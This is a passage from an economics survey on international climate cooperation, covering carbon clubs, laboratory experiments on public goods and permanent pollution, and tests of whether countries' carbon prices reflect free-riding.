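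Bourany's club can make some transfers to poor members, but the donors' right to leave limits these to about 350 billion dollars, about a seventh of what Bourlès and colleagues' agreement requires. (The paper prints "millions", but compares the figure with the 300 billion dollars a year that governments agreed to at the 2024 UN climate summit.)

Clubs also depend on members being willing to impose the tariffs. Outsiders may retaliate, which makes a high carbon tax harder to sustain, although a large enough club can threaten a trade war that outsiders would lose. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy, and prefers separate but linked agreements on individual gases. *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements* considers a stronger threat, in which members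 must accept carbon pricing to keep their existing trade agreements. Governments may then accept a carbon price that they would reject on its own.

Governments have begun to form carbon-pricing coalitions on looser terms. *International carbon taxes would expand under climate proposal* (Schonhardt, 2025) reported in August 2025 that Brazil was promoting a coalition whose members would tax carbon at home and charge fees on certain imports from non-members. That November, Brazil announced an Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, which China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and others joined. IGC's *Carbon Markets* describes it as a platform for learning and for working together to expand and align carbon markets.

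## Do people and governments behave as the equilibrium predicts?

Every estimate of the loss from non-cooperation assumes that countries acting alone play a Nash equilibrium. If they contribute more than the equilibrium predicts, the world is closer to the optimum than estimated, and if they contribute less than their own national interest requires, it is further away. Economists can test the prediction closely in a laboratory because they set the payoffs and can calculate both the equilibrium and the optimum. The evidence about governments is less direct because nobody knows their payoffs.

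### Building up a public good

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, had 129 students at two American universities build up a public good in groups of three or five. Each period, every student received 20 units (16 in groups of five) and divided them between private earnings and a common stock that never decayed. A stock of $g$ paid each member $4\sqrt{g}$ per period. The game had a one-quarter chance of ending after each period, which works like a discount factor of 0.75. Students played ten games and changed groups between them.

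In half of the sessions, students could not take back their contributions. An extra unit then raises each member's payoff by $2/\sqrt{g}$ in this and every later period, or $8/\sqrt{g}$ in total after discounting. A selfish student contributes until this total equals the unit's cost of 1, so the long-run equilibrium stock is 64. A planner counts the benefit to all $n$ members, so the optimal stock is $64n^2$.

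In the other sessions, students could also take units out of the stock. Anyone who adds a unit must then expect the group to withdraw it in the next period and share it out. The equilibrium condition becomes

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{g}} + \frac{0.75}{n} = 1$$

and the equilibrium stock is only about 7 units for three students and 6 for five. The table gives the stocks after about ten periods. The observed figures are medians, and the optimum for five students is the 800 units they could have reached by then.

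| | Equilibrium | Observed | Optimum | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three students, withdrawals allowed | 7 | 16 | 576 | 2% |
| Five students, withdrawals allowed | 6 | 26 | 800 | 3% |
| Three students, contributions final | 44 | 306 | 576 | 49% |
| Five students, contributions final | 42 | 350 | 800 | 41% |

The equilibrium predicts the stock well when students can withdraw from it, but badly when they can't. In both versions of the experiment, median contributions started at 10 to 15 units, while the equilibrium contribution was below 4. When students could withdraw, about a third of all decisions were withdrawals, and the stock soon shrank. When they couldn't, the early excess contributions stayed in the stock.

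That explains only part of the difference. Students whose contributions were final kept adding to the stock long after it had passed 64. They built larger stocks in later games, so inexperience was probably not the reason. They also gave more when the rest of their group had given more in the previous period.

In groups of three that allowed withdrawals, threats could in theory have supported a stock of 520, since members could punish a cheat by running the stock down. Threats could not have supported the full optimum in groups whose contributions were final. The groups with withdrawals did far worse than the others, as the Markov-perfect equilibrium predicts. If students had made the most of such threats, these groups would have done at least as well.

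A fishery resembles the version with withdrawals, because any fleet can catch the fish another leaves. The less hopeful result may matter for the climate too. Although Battaglini and colleagues class global warming as irreversible, a country can cancel out another's abatement by emitting more.

### When do people use threats?

In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020), two players share a growing resource. *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2017) describes this game as a laboratory version of Levhari and Mirman's fish war. Both players do best if they let the resource grow before they use it, and the threat of retaliation could sustain this, but players found it difficult to cooperate. The most common behaviour fitted Markov strategies, which depend only on how much of the resource is left. These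 strategies became less common as the gain from cooperation grew.

Subjects cooperate more in simpler games. Vespa and Wilson started from a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let the players' choices change the payoffs available later. Most subjects cooperated as long as the other player did. Play moved towards the Markov-perfect prediction when the game had more possible states. This supports the prediction for real fisheries and climates, where the stock can take many levels and it is hard to agree on what counts as cheating.

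In the model of *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, even selfish users preserve a resource that regrows fast enough. In the laboratory, groups preserved the resource only when it regrew fast and enough members had shown beforehand that they would follow a costly rule.

### Pollution that never goes away

Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni (2018), in *Carbon is forever*, tested a game much closer to climate change. They recruited 225 volunteers in Bologna, gave the 45 who understood the rules least a separate task, and put the other 180 into groups of four. In each round every player chose emissions $e$ between 1 and 18. The private benefit was $100\ln e$ plus a constant, and each unit did expected damage of 33.4 to the group as a whole, a quarter of it to the player who emitted it. A selfish player sets

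$$\frac{100}{e} = \frac{33.4}{4}$$

and emits 12 units, while the group does best if everyone emits 3. The instructions told players about the optimum. The game continued after each round with a probability of 92 per cent.

Three versions differed only in when the damage occurred. Pollution disappeared after one round, halved every round, or stayed forever, but the total expected damage per unit was the same in all three.

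| | Disappears | Halves | Stays for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average emissions, first round | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Average emissions, all rounds | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Share of gap closed | 29% | 35% | 33% |
| Groups between 3 and 7 in every round | 13% | 12% | 28% |
| Groups between 10 and 14 in every round | 4% | 4% | 5% |

Players closed about a third of the gap in emissions. Because payoffs change less with emissions near the optimum, the same average emissions would close between 39 and 51 per cent of the gap in payoffs if everyone emitted the same amount in every round. Actual emissions varied, so the gain in payoffs was smaller.

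The groups behind these averages also differed widely. Hardly any stayed near the equilibrium throughout. When pollution was permanent, over a quarter stayed fairly close to the optimum, but almost a third ended with average emissions above 15, worse than the equilibrium. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) proposes two ways to model such in-between outcomes, one in which everyone is partly cooperative and one in which some people cooperate and others don't. The Bologna results look more like the second, although players also changed their behaviour during the game.

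Players emitted less at first when pollution was permanent, but their emissions then rose faster. They emitted more as the stock grew, even though another unit did the same damage at any stock level. One explanation is that players treated a large stock as a sign that cooperation had failed. This fits the "greenhouse traps" in Dutta and Radner's theory, in which countries stop limiting their emissions once the stock has passed a target. The stock and the number of rounds rise together, so their effects are hard to separate, but the stock predicted emissions better when Calzolari and colleagues included both.

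How much of the gap players close therefore depends on how long the game lasts. Games with permanent pollution lasted about nine rounds on average, and players would probably have cooperated less in longer ones.

Calzolari and colleagues cite two similar experiments with quite different results. In Sherstyuk and co-authors' 2016 experiment, groups of three closed 49 per cent of the gap, while pairs in Pevnitskaya and Ryvkin's 2013 experiment closed only 10 to 20 per cent. Cooperation in the 2016 experiment was harder to sustain when new players replaced earlier ones, as new governments do.

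### Do richer players give more?

In the Bologna games, each group had two rich and two poor players. A rich player got five times as much output as a poor one from the same emissions. With logarithmic utility, this advantage only adds a constant to the payoff, so both types have the same equilibrium emissions and the same optimal emissions. Rich players emitted 6 to 15 per cent less than poor ones, but the difference was generally not statistically significant. Ghidoni et al. (2017) found similarly small differences in a related game in which climate damage could be random or delayed.

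This restraint did little to even out incomes. Poor players earned 38 to 66 per cent as much as rich ones, depending on the version of the game. In equilibrium they would have earned 41 to 78 per cent as much.

These games test whether rich players feel obliged to do more, but not what happens when poor players have less to give, because everyone could choose from the same range of emissions. An experiment by Tavoni and co-authors (2011) is closer to having separate national budgets. Players started with unequal endowments and could keep their money or pay into a common climate account. If the group's payments fell short of a known target, everyone risked losing whatever they had left.

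Calzolari and colleagues report that strong inequality made cooperation harder in that experiment. The rich gave more than the poor, by a wider margin than in Bologna. Groups in which the rich gave relatively more were more likely to succeed. Like the restricted planner, a rich player could not give money directly to a poor one and could help only by paying more into the account.

However, self-interested players can also reach the target in games that have one. Suppose a player has 20 euros left and a 50% chance of losing it all if the group misses the target. If the group is 8 euros short, paying the 8 leaves the player with 12 for certain, while refusing leaves 10 on average. Reaching the target can then be a Nash equilibrium, though inequality makes it harder for players to agree on who pays what.

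Communication can help people agree. In a 2010 experiment by Janssen and colleagues, groups of five harvested tokens from a simulated field that grew back. Without messages or punishments, they quickly exhausted it. Letting players punish one another at a cost to themselves did not make the group better off, but written messages improved the harvest considerably. The improvement lasted after the messages stopped.

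### How far do these results carry over to governments?

Calzolari and colleagues acknowledge that their players were individuals in small groups and that talking in a laboratory hardly resembles climate negotiations. The stakes were also small, with players earning 17.60 euros on average. Players knew exactly how much damage they were doing, and the instructions told them what would be best for the group. Governments know neither, so these conditions may make cooperation look easier than it is.

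People with relevant experience do not always cooperate more than students. Noussair and co-authors (2015) put experienced recreational fishers into groups of four, with a rule that large catches reduced what the group could catch later. They found no evidence that the fishers cooperated.

Governments also differ from individuals because they answer to voters and interest groups. A cabinet may want to cut emissions but lack the votes, or it may close coal plants to clean the air at home even if it cares nothing for foreigners. Evidence about governments therefore has to come from what they do.

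### Do large countries charge more for carbon?

Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, looked for a pattern that free-riding would leave in the data. Suppose countries differ only in population. A selfish government counts the damage to its own citizens, so its carbon price $\tau_i$ is proportional to its population $P_i$:

$$\frac{\tau_i}{\tau_j} = \frac{P_i}{P_j}$$

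The rule holds for any costs and benefits of abatement, as long as they are the same for everybody. A government that cared equally about people everywhere would set a price that did not depend on its own country's size. Letting countries form coalitions would strengthen the pattern, because in the model a coalition has at most two members and always includes the largest country.

The table compares the rule with each country's actual carbon price in 2020, averaged over all its emissions. The selfish prices are calculated by assuming that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide and that countries bear this damage in proportion to their populations.

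| | Population | Selfish price | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 331 million | $4.20 | $0.73 |
| Japan | 126 million | $1.60 | $1.93 |
| Sweden | 10 million | $0.13 | $67.40 |

Schmidt and colleagues found no significant relationship between population and carbon price across 195 countries. They also found none when they excluded China and India, looked only at European countries, or looked only at countries with a carbon price. In the last group, the result was the same after they controlled for income, emissions per head, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels, air pollution and expected climate damage.

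The lack of a relationship is evidence against free-riding only if the data are precise enough to detect one. In the full sample, each additional percentage point of world population is associated with a carbon price 22 cents lower (p = 0.49), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −85 to +41 cents. If a tonne does 100 dollars of damage worldwide, free-riding predicts a rise of one dollar per percentage point, which is well outside the interval. If the damage is instead 25 dollars, the carbon price set by Lang's planner with Negishi weights, the predicted rise is 25 cents, which is inside it. The test therefore rejects this simple version of free-riding only if worldwide damage exceeds roughly 40 dollars a tonne.

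Population is the wrong measure of size in Nordhaus's version of the rule, where the selfish price depends on a country's share of world output. India's share of output is much smaller than its share of population, so a low Indian price is less surprising under that rule. Schmidt and colleagues control for income per head, but their regressions add its effect to that of population, while in the theory the two multiply.

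Members of the European Union share an emissions trading scheme, so a small member's carbon price partly reflects a decision by the whole bloc. High prices in small European countries may therefore result from the agreement rather than from what each government would have chosen alone. The scheme can't fully explain Sweden's high prices, because Sweden also has a high carbon tax of its own.

A government can cut emissions without pricing carbon, for example by subsidising wind power or setting standards for cars, so it may be making a real effort even if its carbon price is low. It can also tax fuel mainly to raise revenue, so a high carbon price may reflect purely domestic aims.

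### Prices below the national interest

Free-riding explains why a government would ignore damage abroad but not damage at home. In Hillebrand's model, self-interest alone would lead the United States to charge 15 to 18 dollars a tonne, but its actual price in 2020 was 73 cents. Even if other policies added the equivalent of several dollars a tonne, the country would have done less than the equilibrium predicts.

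Sweden's carbon price is far higher than climate damage within Sweden would justify. If the country's share of climate damage equals its share of world population, a government that counted only damage at home would charge 67 dollars a tonne only if each tonne of carbon dioxide did more than 50,000 dollars of damage worldwide. Even Bilal and Känzig's high estimate was 1,056 dollars. Sweden may also be acting out of concern for people abroad, or to raise revenue, clean its air or set an example.

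A government that cares about the whole world may even set a carbon price above the best worldwide price. If damage per tonne rises with total emissions, each tonne does more harm when other countries abate too little, so the price that covers this harm is higher than it would be if everyone cooperated. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why experts in a survey recommended higher carbon prices for single countries than for the world as a whole. The experts could assume that their country would also charge for the carbon in its imports.

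Other research points to domestic politics. In a 2020 study of more than 200 national and regional jurisdictions, cited by Schmidt and colleagues, Levi and co-authors found that good governance and public belief in climate change were the best predictors of carbon prices, and that heavy use of fossil fuels was a major barrier. In a survey by Kornek and co-authors the same year, experts from the UN climate negotiations and the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle. They rated free-riding as very important less often than most other obstacles on the list.

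Free-riding may still matter despite these findings, because lack of cooperation could be part of the reason for domestic resistance. An industry may oppose a carbon price because its foreign competitors don't pay one, and voters may ask why they should pay when other countries do not. An agreement would make these objections much weaker.

The cause still matters for policy. If governments price carbon below the level their national interest requires, they could close part of the gap to the optimum without a treaty. Schmidt and colleagues argue that charges on the carbon in imports would help more than trade sanctions if the main obstacle is fear of foreign competition, and that informing the public would help more if the obstacle is lack of support. But sanctions might work even then, because exporters facing tariffs abroad would have a reason to lobby for a carbon price at home.
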